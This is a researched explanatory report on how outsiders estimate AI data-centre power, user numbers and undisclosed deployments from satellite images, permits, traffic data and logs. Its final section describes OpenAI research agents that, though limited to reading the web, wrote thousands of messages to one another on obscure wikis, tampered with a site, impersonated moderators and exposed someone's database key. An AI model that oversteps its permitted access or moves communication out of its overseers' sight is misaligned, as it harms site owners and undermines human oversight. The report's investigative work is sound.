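### How accurate are the power estimates?

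The calculation above began with a known 100 megawatts, but outsiders often have to estimate the power too. Epoch AI estimates it mainly from cooling equipment, since computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. It used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to relate a cooling unit's capacity to visible features, such as the number and diameter of its fans. It multiplies the capacity per unit by the number of units, then divides by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies.

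At Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these figures, a model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed the water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to almost the same cooling capacity.

The model's first estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site was 1.5 gigawatts, far too high for a building of that size, because Epoch AI had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Specifications suggest that even when the equipment is identified correctly, the true capacity could be half or twice the estimate. But where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, such as one based on a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI's analysis also suggests that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of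 the true value.

Allowing for a factor of 1.4 in the example would widen the range to between 1.6 × 10^25 and 3.1 × 10^26 but would not change the conclusions about the two thresholds. Most of the uncertainty comes from utilisation and the training share, and sharper pictures of the roof would not reduce it.

Other researchers can repeat only part of this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method but does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, while the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its satellite-based model to companies. Most of the sites in Epoch AI's database are in the United States, where permits are relatively easy to find. The database has begun to cover more of the world. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page lists a November 2026 report on Huawei's data centre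 at Horinger in China.

### The dispute over xAI's turbines

The best-documented comparison of outside images with permits concerns xAI, whose first large data centre, Colossus 1, opened in South Memphis in June 2024. In April 2025 a coalition of local and conservation groups, without inspectors or access to the site, obtained aerial photographs of it. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number...* reported 35 gas turbines with a combined capacity of 422 megawatts, about the same as a nearby public power plant. xAI had applied for permits for fewer turbines and had received none.

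A consultant for xAI said in a webinar that the 35 turbines needed no permits because temporary sources could stay for up to 364 days. The mayor of Memphis said that only 15 were in active use. Willison, citing the Guardian, noted that thermal images then showed 33 of the 35 giving off heat. The mayor's figure did not match the images, though it could have been right on another day.

In May 2025, Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Removes Gas Turbines From Memphis Data Center After Public Outcry* reported that xAI had permission to run 15 turbines, but the county health department did not approve those 15 until July. That permit did not cover every turbine on the site. Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* reported that a thermal image from 1 July showed 24 still there.

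Opponents appealed, and in December 2025 the county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal by six votes to one. The Memphis Flyer reported that the health department's lawyers told the board the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had said temporary turbines needed no permit. xAI's lawyers said that air quality had improved since the turbines arrived. On 15 January 2026, the EPA published a rule restating its long-standing position that such turbines need permits.

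By then the dispute had spread to the Southaven turbines, which power xAI's second data centre, Colossus 2, just across the state line. Mississippi's environment department had accepted in 2025 that the turbines needed no permit as long as they stayed on trailers and ran for less than twelve months. In late January 2026 the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight flew a drone with a thermal camera over the site. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reported 27 turbines, 15 of them running. Public records showed xAI had used 18 of the 27 since at least November. xAI did not reply to Floodlight's questions. The EPA declined to discuss the turbines and referred Floodlight to local authorities. The state said the new federal rule had not changed the exemption under Mississippi law.

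xAI then added 19 turbines between 25 March and 2 May. The state told Mississippi Today on 6 May that xAI had notified it of them "this week", so the first may have been on site for almost six weeks before the regulator was told. The Memphis Flyer described emails, obtained by opponents, in which a state official asked xAI's consultant about the 19 turbines and received an inventory of all 46.

| Date | Site | Turbines | Evidence |
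|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Memphis | 35 present, 33 of them hot | Aerial and thermal images |
| 1 July 2025 | Memphis | 24 present | Thermal image |
| Late January 2026 | Southaven | 27 present, 15 running | Thermal drone images and public records |
| Early May 2026 | Southaven | 46 present | Inventory from xAI's consultant |
| Mid-July 2026 (date of report) | Southaven | 59 installed | Regulators' emails |
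| End of July 2026 | Southaven | 69 present | State order |

On 14 July, Stanciuc (2026) reported the count of 59 in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, which described emails from regulators. xAI's consultant had given the state a count of 46 in May, and the dates in the state's later list imply about 60 turbines at the end of June and 69 by mid-July. The public, and sometimes the state, learned the numbers late. Much of the difference between the published numbers therefore reflects when the turbines were counted and who had been told, although the headline suggests that xAI had concealed half of them.

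xAI had also not broken any duty to report the additions, as the state understood its rules. Rozier (2026), in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*, reported that the company added turbines without prior notice and that the regulator said it needed to give none. Asked in May whether there was any limit on their number, the regulator replied that it was "evaluating the situation".

The state's order of 30 July set dates for retiring all 69 temporary units. It allowed 13 to run beyond the original twelve months, three of them by up to five months, because supply problems had delayed the permanent turbines. The last temporary units must stop by 14 July 2027. xAI said it was removing them rapidly as it brought permanent power online, and was spending millions of dollars on quieter equipment and sound walls.

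Mississippi permitted 41 permanent turbines with a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts in March 2026, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. The state's permit board upheld the permit after a hearing on 9 and 10 November, according to Ireland's *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (2026).

The NAACP sued over the temporary turbines in April 2026 and asked in May for an injunction to stop the pollution while the case continues. The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, arguing that cutting off the power would threaten AI innovation and national security. In October the court issued two rulings refusing requests from the government and xAI to dismiss the case. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reported that the second ruling rejected xAI's central argument, that turbines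 on trailers are "mobile sources" exempt from permits. That ruling allowed the claims to proceed but did not decide the whole case. On 30 November the federal government asked for permission to appeal (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*), and there was still no reported ruling on the injunction.

### What the turbines show about computing

Outsiders used cameras to establish that xAI had far more generating equipment than its permits covered, and roughly when the equipment arrived. This is strong evidence that xAI's power capacity was growing, but estimating compute from power capacity takes several more steps, each of which adds uncertainty.

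The number of turbines is a poor measure even of power, because turbines differ in size. The 35 in Memphis averaged about 12 megawatts each. Southaven had at least 27 in April 2026, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts, or about 18 each, according to the NAACP's complaint. By July, the plant's 69 turbines had a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, according to Gaffney, or about 26 each. The number of turbines had increased by a factor of about 2.6 since the complaint, while capacity had increased by a factor of about 3.6.

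Installed capacity also exceeds the power in use. If the 15 turbines that Floodlight filmed in January were of average size and running at full load, they produced about 275 of the 495 megawatts. Under the assumptions in the earlier example, 275 megawatts would supply about 157,000 chips and 495 megawatts about 283,000. Some of the other turbines may have been spares or installed for chips that had not yet arrived.

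Turbine records can also understate a site's power. By the end of summer 2025, Colossus 1 ran on both its permitted turbines and the public grid, according to Earthjustice, so an investigator who looked only at turbines would have missed part of its supply. Matching turbines to the data centre is harder for Colossus 2 because the turbines are in Mississippi and the data centre is in Tennessee, so neither state's files cover the whole system.

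None of these records shows what the chips were calculating. Gaffney says the company is training Grok at Colossus 2. *Court Rejects Government's Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes the data centre more broadly as supporting the Grok platform, which could include answering users' questions. Both descriptions may be right, and a permit or a thermal image would look the same in either case. The growth from 27 to 69 turbines could have powered a much larger training run, a surge in users, or a series of experiments that never became a product.

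### Training or inference?

Epoch AI's estimates have the same limit. It defines an AI data centre as one that may be used to experiment on, train or deploy models, and its figures describe the capacity of the chips, whatever they are used for. A reader can use that capacity to estimate the largest training run the site could support, but any runs that took place there may have been far smaller.

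Electricity data, if detailed enough, could help show whether a developer is training a model or running one for users. A large training run typically keeps thousands of chips working in sync for weeks, so power use stays high, with brief dips when the chips pause together. A chatbot's power use tends to rise and fall with its users' daily activity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls distinguishing these patterns "workload classification". It concludes that measurements such as power draw may distinguish development from deployment, but are too coarse to show whether a developer has broken a rule against a particular kind of development or deployment.

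The two patterns also overlap. A company can answer queued requests at night, which flattens the daily cycle, and agents working inside the company may run around the clock. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the model generates many answers and learns from the ones that score well, so much of the work in a training run is inference. An investigator who counted all steady power use as training could therefore overestimate the training share, and one who looked for the classic training pattern might miss a reinforcement learning run.

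Few outsiders have minute-by-minute data on a site's power use. A satellite that passes every few days cannot record such changes, and the utility's meter readings are usually confidential. Records from on-site power plants may be a partial substitute. The Memphis permit requires xAI to record every startup and shutdown of its 15 permitted turbines, according to Ars Technica. These logs could show when demand changed sharply, but they would miss most of the detail if the turbines run steadily while the grid or batteries absorb the variation.

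Even an exact total of training compute would not measure how capable the resulting model is, because developers can improve models without using more compute.

### Clusters that nobody has declared

When a developer has to declare its data centres to a regulator or another state, outside records can help check the declaration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, published in July 2025, describes two ways of hiding large-scale computing. A developer can use a declared cluster for an undeclared purpose, for example by training a model on chips it says are serving customers. Or it can run an undeclared cluster, inside a known data centre or elsewhere. According to the paper, a developer intent on cheating would choose whichever is harder to detect, so strong checks on known sites are of limited value if hidden ones are easy to build.

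Satellite images and open-source intelligence (news reports, social media posts and other public information) can point to possible hidden sites, and an inspection can then establish what is there. Documents from suppliers of specialised data centre equipment may also help. Financial audits and simple plausibility checks can test whether a company's spending fits its declarations. The paper's example is an AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations.

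The paper treats all of these as supplements, because a determined state could evade them even if investigators used them well. It could put a data centre underground, underwater or inside a disguised building, or spread training over many small clusters. Small clusters are a serious problem for methods like Epoch AI's, which are better at finding large sites. Epoch AI acknowledges that data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute.

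However, avoiding satellite detection can expose a project to whistleblowers or intelligence agencies, which is partly why the paper says supplementary checks are likely to be useful. For example, only a few companies have experience with underwater data centres, so a state that hired one would create new witnesses.

Its six main "layers" of verification mostly depend on access that independent researchers do not have. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use inside the data centre. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The sensor layer is the most similar to the power calculation above. Inspectors would check whether the work a developer declares accounts for the compute implied by the site's measured power, and would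 rerun parts of that work to confirm that the developer had described it correctly. Most of the uncertainty in the 100-megawatt example came from guesses about utilisation and the training share, which this approach could replace with measurements.

The technical layers still need much more research before states could rely on them against a determined opponent. Whistleblower programmes need much less preparation, and the people who run a cluster may know what it is for. How useful these programmes are depends on how many people know and how loyal they are, and they could become less useful as AI takes over more of the engineering.

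## Can outside records reveal new users and new uses?

The power records in Southaven could not show whether xAI was training a larger model or serving more people. To learn about a system's users, an investigator needs other records and has to ask separately how many people use the system, who they are, and what they use it for, because one can change without the others. For example, a chatbot can gain 50 million users who closely resemble its existing ones, and a police force can start using an old tool for immigration cases without adding users.

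### How many people use ChatGPT?

In June 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had one billion monthly users, but it now gives a weekly figure of more than 1.2 billion, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). Weekly users also count as monthly users, so the current monthly figure must be at least as high, but outsiders cannot tell how much higher. Someone who opens ChatGPT once a month appears in every monthly count but in only about one weekly count in four. For the same reason, TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* warns against comparing ChatGPT's weekly figure with competitors' monthly ones, such as Google's one billion for the Gemini app.

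The dates are also vague. Kantrowitz's *OpenAI* quotes Adam Fry, who leads the consumer version of ChatGPT, as saying in November 2026 that weekly users had risen from 1 billion to 1.2 billion in the last two months. But OpenAI had already reported 1.2 billion by late September, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. Fry was probably describing growth in August and September, so an investigator who relied on the interview alone would date the surge too late.

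Outside firms estimate traffic without relying on these announcements. The analytics company Similarweb combines a panel of internet users with data from partners and internet providers, automated crawling, and direct measurements from some websites, as Xataka's *ChatGPT sigue siendo el rey, pero ya no es tan intocable* explains. It estimated 5.9 billion visits to ChatGPT's website in September 2026. The marketing agency Graphite also used Similarweb data but included mobile apps, and arrived at 61.35 billion visits for the same month, according to the Russian-language article *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026). Including the apps also put Claude ahead of Gemini:

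| Share of visits to AI assistants | Websites only, September 2026 | Websites and apps, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 56.4% | 81.4% |
| Gemini | 25.0% | 5% |
| Claude | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek | 3.4% | 4% |

Visits are a poor measure of how many people use a service. Divided among 1.2 billion weekly users, the website figure comes to about five visits each in September, and Graphite's to about 51. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) reports that average monthly visits to generative AI sites grew by 70% in a year, while unique visitors grew by 57%, to 655 million. Treating visits as people would have exaggerated the growth in users. The 655 million is compatible with OpenAI's higher figure of one billion for ChatGPT alone, because Similarweb's figure is an average for the year to May 2026 and appears to leave out apps.

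Website figures also miss people who use a model through another company's product. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) notes that these figures understate the use of Microsoft's Copilot, which is built into Windows and Office, and of DeepSeek, whose open-weight models people also run elsewhere. A developer could reach millions of new people through a partner's app without any visible change in its own site's traffic.

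OECD.AI's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* compares traffic estimates with other sources. It takes Similarweb's counts of unique visitors to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites, removes the overlap between the three, and divides by population. For the last quarter of 2025, this gave an average usage rate of 27% across the countries studied. Microsoft's estimate was 30%, and a Eurostat survey found that just under 33% of people aged 16 to 74 in the EU had used generative AI in the previous three months. The survey's figure is higher partly because it included apps and other tools, and counted anyone who had used one even once in those three months.

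Across countries, the OECD.AI estimates had a correlation of 0.63 with Eurostat's, so each accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the other. The estimates are good enough to show that use is growing quickly, but they are weak evidence of a modest change in a single country.

### The European figures

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI publishes the average number of monthly "recipients" in the EU over six months. The unit and period are fixed, which makes the figures easier to compare over time, but they cover only ChatGPT search, the part of ChatGPT that looks things up online. Search Engine Land reported 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025, up from 11.2 million in the previous period and just below the European Commission's threshold of 45 million for a "very large" service. The next figure, for the six months to September 2025, was 120.4 million.

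In April 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate ChatGPT, according to Williams and Meijer's *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act*. It designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August, eleven months after the end of the period in which the average first passed the threshold. By then OpenAI's figure was 159.1 million. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties for very large services. In December 2026, ChatGPT therefore has the new legal status, but the duties do not yet apply. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* now gives an average of 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026.

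ChatGPT has more users in the EU than this average, because many conversations never involve a web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) observe in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission's decision does not appear to separate search from ordinary chat, and that it is unclear how far the duties extend to chat. OpenAI says it calculated the average only to comply with the law and that nobody should use it for other purposes.

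The European figure may also be too high as a count of people. About 330 million people aged 16 to 74 live in the EU, so Eurostat's survey implies roughly 110 million users of all generative AI tools in 2025, but OpenAI reported 120.4 million for ChatGPT search alone. The gap may arise because OpenAI's figure counts a person twice if they have two accounts, or use both a phone and a browser that is not logged in. The survey also left out children under 16 and may have taken place earlier in a year of rapid growth. The gap is therefore a good reason not to treat "recipients" as a count of people, but it is not evidence that OpenAI misreported anything.

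Averaging over six months also hides sudden changes. If OpenAI opened ChatGPT search to 30 million new people in September, the average for April to September would rise by only five million, which nobody would notice in a period when the average rose by 26 million anyway.

### Who the users are and what they do

Traffic panels give some information about who uses a chatbot. The OECD.AI team found that the share of visitors aged 35 and over rose from 38% to 48% between February 2024 and February 2026. The team also found that Claude's users often visited GitHub, where programmers share code, and inferred that many used Claude for work. This inference is plausible but indirect, since a list of visited websites does not show what anyone asked Claude to do.

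AI companies know much more about their users than outside records show, but they choose what to publish. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) covers only individual plans, so it would not show rapid adoption by companies or ministries with business accounts. Anthropic disclosed in November 2026 that it had about 40 million customers, but did not separate consumers from businesses.

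Claims about what people use a system for also depend heavily on definitions. Fry told Kantrowitz that ChatGPT handles about 20% as many search-like queries as Google, whereas the marketing software company Ahrefs had estimated 12% from data for mid-2025. Use may have grown, but the two may also have counted different things. OpenAI reportedly counts every question that triggers a web search and has not said which Google figure it used. *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (Southern, 2026) describes a usage report that dropped such comparisons because they were no longer reliable.

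A new use can also appear without new users. On 2 December 2026 OpenAI made "dots", AI agents that run continuously, available on its $20-a-month plan. If OpenAI had not announced this, outsiders could not have detected it from the weekly user count, because the subscribers were already users.

### Gaps in public inventories

Government inventories name the agency and the purpose, so investigators can compare them with other public documents. In 2025 California reported that its agencies used no high-risk automated systems, meaning those that help make important decisions about people's lives. Journalists at CalMatters found this surprising because the state's corrections department had reported using software to predict how people would behave after release. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office had also reported on a fraud detection system that paused unemployment benefits for 600,000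 people around the end of 2020.

In June 2026 California reported six high-risk AI systems, according to *California admits using high-risk AI*, a CalMatters article published by KPBS. They included software to predict reoffending, check unemployment claims, and detect students' use of AI in their assignments. The state's technology department said it had found more systems because it had questioned agencies more thoroughly and met with them. This explanation is credible, but it does not establish why the agencies' first answers were wrong.

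The increase in California's reported total from zero to six systems in a year was mostly a change in reporting, so comparing only the two totals would overstate how many systems were new. The corrections department had used COMPAS, its program for predicting reoffending, for at least a decade.

The new report still omitted Poppy, a state AI assistant that uses models such as Claude, and California State University's contract with OpenAI for a version of ChatGPT. These omissions may be correct, because a general chatbot counts as high-risk only if agencies use it to make or assist decisions with a serious effect on people. Contracts rarely show whether they do.

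The Small Business Administration (SBA), a federal agency that supports small companies, reported no AI uses despite publicly acknowledging that it used AI to detect fraud in loan programmes and to screen applications for pandemic relief. Senator Joni Ernst asked about this contradiction in 2024. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, investigated and reported in May 2026. *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* (Collins, 2026) notes that federal agencies had been required to disclose AI uses since 2020, but the SBA published its first inventory in March 2026.

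The GAO also found different causes in different years. From 2021 to 2023, officials believed the agency had nothing to report. In 2024, they had an internal inventory but did not publish it, citing missing documentation and staff turnover. Both cases looked the same from outside. The agency accepted the GAO's recommendation to set up reporting procedures, but was still developing them as of April 2026.

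Automated trackers can help outsiders notice when an agency's account of its AI use changes. The APS AI Tracker stores dated copies of Australian agencies' AI statements and uses Claude to summarise the differences. Its page *Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet* lists four copies from November 2025 onwards and one substantive change, on 3 September 2026. The department had added a promise not to let the public interact directly with AI without a human intermediary. The new text was dated 1 May, so the department may have published it late, or the tracker may have missed it for several months.

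The tracker's automated summary also needs checking. It lists the department's public-facing AI as "yes, with human review", but the department only promised human review for any such use and did not confirm that any exists. The department's statement did not classify its AI uses by type or field, so what its staff do with AI could change without any change to the text.

### Audit logs from licence-plate cameras

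An audit log can show individual uses, including ones the equipment's owner did not expect. Flock, an American company, sells cameras that read licence plates and software that lets police search the results across many towns. The software logs each search with the searcher's agency and a stated reason. In *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* (2025), Koebler and Cox of the news site 404 Media examined a log that researchers had obtained from the police in Danville, Illinois, through a records request.

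The log included searches by police departments across the country, with reasons such as "immigration" and "ICE" (Immigration and Customs Enforcement). After asking police departments about the searches, Koebler and Cox reported that local and state police had made more than 4,000 searches for federal authorities or with a possible immigration purpose. ICE had no contract with Flock at the time, so its procurement records would not have revealed these searches.

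*Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a similar study of Washington state by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, used logs obtained through records requests to compare the agencies that had searched each police department's data with those the department had agreed to share with. At least eight departments had shared data directly with the US Border Patrol at some point in 2025. The Border Patrol also appeared to have had access to the data of at least ten departments that had not explicitly authorised it. In August 2025 Flock's chief executive acknowledged and paused limited pilot projects with two federal agencies, and admitted that the company had communicated poorly.

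These logs are strong evidence of which agency searched, because the software recorded it automatically, but weaker evidence of why, because an officer typed the reason. "ICE" might refer to a criminal case, and an officer who wrote only "investigation" could have been working on an immigration case. Adding up several departments' logs can also overstate the number of searches, because a nationwide search leaves an entry in the log of every department whose cameras it covers. An entry doesn't show whether the search found a car or led to an arrest.

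### Officials' chatbot logs

Chatbot logs record what an official asked for and what the chatbot wrote, so investigators can compare them with the documents the official later issued. Two public broadcasters, Cascade PBS and KNKX, requested two years of ChatGPT logs from nearly a dozen cities in Washington state and received thousands of pages. In one log, an assistant to the mayor of Bellingham asked ChatGPT to write a letter supporting a grant application by the Lummi Nation, a Native American tribe. About half the sentences in the final letter fully or partly matched ChatGPT's text, according to HeraldNet's *Everett officials, among others in WA, using ChatGPT for government work* (2025).

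State guidance called for labels on AI-generated government documents, but the journalists found none on the records they reviewed. The mayor said officials had discussed labels, but she did not think they would ultimately be necessary because AI was becoming so common. The story focused on Bellingham and Everett because they had answered the request fastest and most fully. It therefore proves that officials in those cities used ChatGPT, but not that they used it more than officials elsewhere.

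In Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people in Georgia, a reporter obtained 1,974 of the city manager's ChatGPT sessions from November 2023 to September 2026. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) describes how the manager asked ChatGPT to adapt another county's draft rules for data centres. The city council passed the resulting ordinance 3–0 in March 2026, then rescinded it two months later because there had been no public hearing. Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* adds that the ordinance referred to a type of zoning district that Kingsland reportedly does not have.

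The closest match was an anti-discrimination policy that ChatGPT wrote from a one-sentence prompt. The council adopted it four days later with only the contact details changed, according to the AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026). Nobody had told the council that ChatGPT wrote it, though Kingsland had no AI policy requiring disclosure. The manager maintained that every ordinance gets human review. The logs can't disprove that, because someone could have read the text carefully without changing it or leaving a record. But a city official who had read an ordinance on water systems before the vote told Transformer that he didn't recognise one of its fees and another was a mistake.

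A Pennsylvania case provides much weaker evidence. The broadcaster WITF asked more than two dozen state agencies for ChatGPT logs, but the state withheld nearly all of them and released one. In it, an employee had asked ChatGPT to summarise an article on land-use reform, and some of the ideas later appeared in the governor's housing plan. The administration said it had no need to disclose any AI use because the summary had not meaningfully influenced the plan. WVIA's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials' AI conversations may be limited* notes that housing advocates commonly propose the same reforms, so the overlap is weak evidence that the plan drew on the log.

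The date of the Pennsylvania log is also uncertain. WVIA attributes it to a pilot project that ran throughout 2024, but reports that the employee used ChatGPT 5.2. The Kingsland manager's account switched to GPT-5 only in August 2025, so the conversation probably took place after the pilot, or one of WVIA's two details is wrong.

### Contracts, licences and actual use

Procurement records can understate the number of users, as Pennsylvania's spending shows. The state paid OpenAI more than $7,500 a month for licences for roughly 300 employees. Another 2,200 or so used other AI tools, such as Microsoft Copilot, which the state received as part of a general Microsoft agreement. An investigator who searched for contracts with AI companies would find the 300 but could easily miss the second group, which was about seven times as large. In Kingsland, the manager used a free account, so there was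 no purchase to find.

Procurement matching can also suggest use where there is little or none. The Defense Department's agreement with OpenAI had a $200 million ceiling, but the department committed only about 1% of that at signing. California State University's contract shows that it bought access to ChatGPT but doesn't show how many students opened it or what they asked. A contract is still useful because it identifies the supplier, the agency and the dates, which an investigator can use to request logs or invoices.

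Invoices help only if the price depends on use. If an agency paid per request, its bills would show roughly how much it used the system, and a sudden increase might point to a new use. Pennsylvania's licences cost about $25 per employee per month, whether the employee uses ChatGPT every day or has never logged in.

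## How did outsiders trace AI agents that their developer had not disclosed?

User counts, contracts and public inventories rarely cover a model that only its developer uses. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was running AI agents internally on research tasks, and the agents left thousands of messages for one another on other people's websites. Outside researchers found the messages and traced them to OpenAI before the company had publicly mentioned them. Testing ChatGPT or reading its changelog would not have revealed the deployment or the agents' behavior, because the agents were running internally and were not part of a new product version.

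### How researchers found the messages

On 4 September, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026) reported about 18,000 posts by AI agents. Most were on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that had received 20 edits in the previous decade.

The agents appeared to be taking a timed test of web research, usually with five questions. One agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question and about a minute for each later one. Many agents received questions that others had already answered, so a shared page of answers was very useful to them. Although they were allowed only to read the web, they found a way to leave text on old wikis.

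The researchers had been looking for stray agents since July, when other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Willison writes that they asked Kimi K3, a language model, which kinds of website software might let visitors write when they should only be able to read. Its answers included early wikis. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that the search led the researchers to DseWiki in late August.

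DseWiki was unusually useful for tracing the agents because it publishes both its edit history and its visitors' network addresses. A moderator had deleted many of the agents' pages, but the researchers rebuilt nearly all of them from the history. They could not see the agents' reasoning, which only OpenAI holds, and were unsure whether the task was part of training or testing.

### Five links to OpenAI

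The agents used more than 3,700 different names, about half of which suggested a connection with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". Anyone can sign a post that way, so the names gave the researchers a lead but were weak evidence. Each agent had apparently been given a different random date, so "Mar26" does not mean that the agent was active in March.

Network addresses are harder to fake. Of roughly 17,000 edits on DseWiki that appeared to come from agents, 98.5% came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's Azure cloud. Such an address identifies the owner of the machine but not the customer renting it. OpenAI rents many machines from Azure, and Von Arx and colleagues consider it the leading AI developer that relies most on Azure, but thousands of other companies use Azure too. The large number of edits provides little further evidence of who ran the agents, since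 one customer with one set of machines could have made them all.

OpenAI also publishes the IP addresses that its models use to open web pages during a conversation. Within several minutes of an edit from Azure, one of these addresses usually requested the same page. The researchers counted 380,901 requests from these addresses in June, an average of one every seven seconds, so timing alone would not link a request to an edit. Because the pages also matched, the requests are good evidence that OpenAI's models were reading what the agents wrote. They do not show who directed the models to do so, because any ChatGPT user can ask the chatbot to open a page.

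From 21 June, the wiki also had visitors who browsed like people. Thirteen of their addresses were in blocks that a public registry lists under "OpenAI OpCo, LLC". The researchers attributed another 42 addresses to OpenAI employees because those visitors behaved similarly, which is weaker evidence than a registry entry. The 4 September version called the visitors' addresses "OpenAI-related", while a later version calls them employee addresses. The registry directly supports only "OpenAI-related". On their own, the visits show that people on OpenAI's network were interested in the wiki, which they might have been because someone told them that strangers were using the company's name there.

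The agents had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days when they abruptly stopped on 22 June, a day after these visits began. They returned only briefly, on 1 and 2 July. To see how much this timing is worth, suppose that OpenAI, if it controlled the agents, had a 50% chance of stopping them the day after it noticed them. Suppose also that an unrelated project had a 1 in 30 chance of ending on that day. The likelihood ratio is then

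0.5 ÷ (1/30) = 15

Both probabilities are guesses, but a coincidence would be quite unlikely. Visits peaked on 26 June, when 33 of the addresses appeared. The agents had been silent for four days by then, which would fit an internal investigation after the run ended.

### Could a customer have run the agents?

A prankster could have invented the names but would have had difficulty sending requests from OpenAI's own network. An outside customer is a much more plausible alternative to an internal deployment. A company could rent machines from Azure and run OpenAI's models on them, and its agents might well call themselves OpenAI researchers and use OpenAI's tool for opening pages. If OpenAI's staff had noticed the misuse and suspended the account, that would also explain the visits and the sudden halt. All five links fit this explanation almost as well as they fit an internal deployment, so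 they provide little evidence for one over the other.

Von Arx and colleagues therefore relied on other arguments. Running so many agents for six weeks would have been unusual and expensive for anyone outside an AI company. OpenAI sold access to cloud machines for its programming agents, but customers had no way to start them automatically in large numbers, so a customer would have had to build its own system. The agents also tried to tamper with the wiki and impersonate its moderators. The researchers thought the safeguards on OpenAI's public models would probably have blocked at least one of these attempts.

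They also could not find the test questions in any public set. This was probably the weakest argument, because a customer can write private tests too. The argument from cost depends on the customer's budget, and the one about safeguards holds only if the safeguards worked. Together, the arguments made an internal deployment considerably more likely, but they did not rule out a customer.

OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that the agents were its own. Its statement, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces in full, refers to the incident "where our agents wrote to several internet sites". The company did not list the sites or confirm particular posts, so linking the agents to any further site still required separate evidence.

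### Searching other sites

Others began looking within hours. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and phrases, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, reviewed the findings of six sets of investigators. Many had looked for identical strings of data, similar usernames or the same obscure questions, such as how common cancer was in Iowa.

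The software developer Kenneth Russell DeGraff found traces on at least 10 sites, a volunteer group called Swarmchasers on at least 14, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI on 18, and Von Arx's group on 23. Reuters could not verify every claim, but most of the investigators identified the same core group of wikis, text-sharing sites and link shorteners. Because they had all started from the same wiki data, their agreement is weaker corroboration than it seems, and the overlap between their lists would be a poor basis for estimating how many sites nobody had found.

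The most convincing matches involved long, arbitrary details. Inc. Russia reports that DeGraff found links to the same two US budget documents, with identical file and folder numbers, on a Polish forum and a wiki about games. Two unrelated groups would be unlikely to choose the same two files and post them on obscure hobby sites in the same weeks, even if both were looking up the federal budget. The forum also had almost 120 messages about the Iowa cancer statistics, most of them from 16 June, the day activity on the German wiki suddenly increased.

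Such a match links one set of posts to another, but the investigator still needs separate evidence linking them to a company. OpenAI's admission about DseWiki provides that evidence for sites that share long strings with the wiki. A site with only a few agent-like posts has no such connection, and Axios reported that volunteers had not traced most of the new finds to any company.

DeGraff also found records that he chose not to publish in full. Agents had stored their requests to an FBI crime database on the public statistics page of a Vanderbilt University link shortener. The requests included a working access key that belonged to someone else. He reported the key to the FBI and the university without testing it. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, the database holds public crime figures, and the researchers stressed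 that the agents had not broken into private FBI files.

### Two groups of agents

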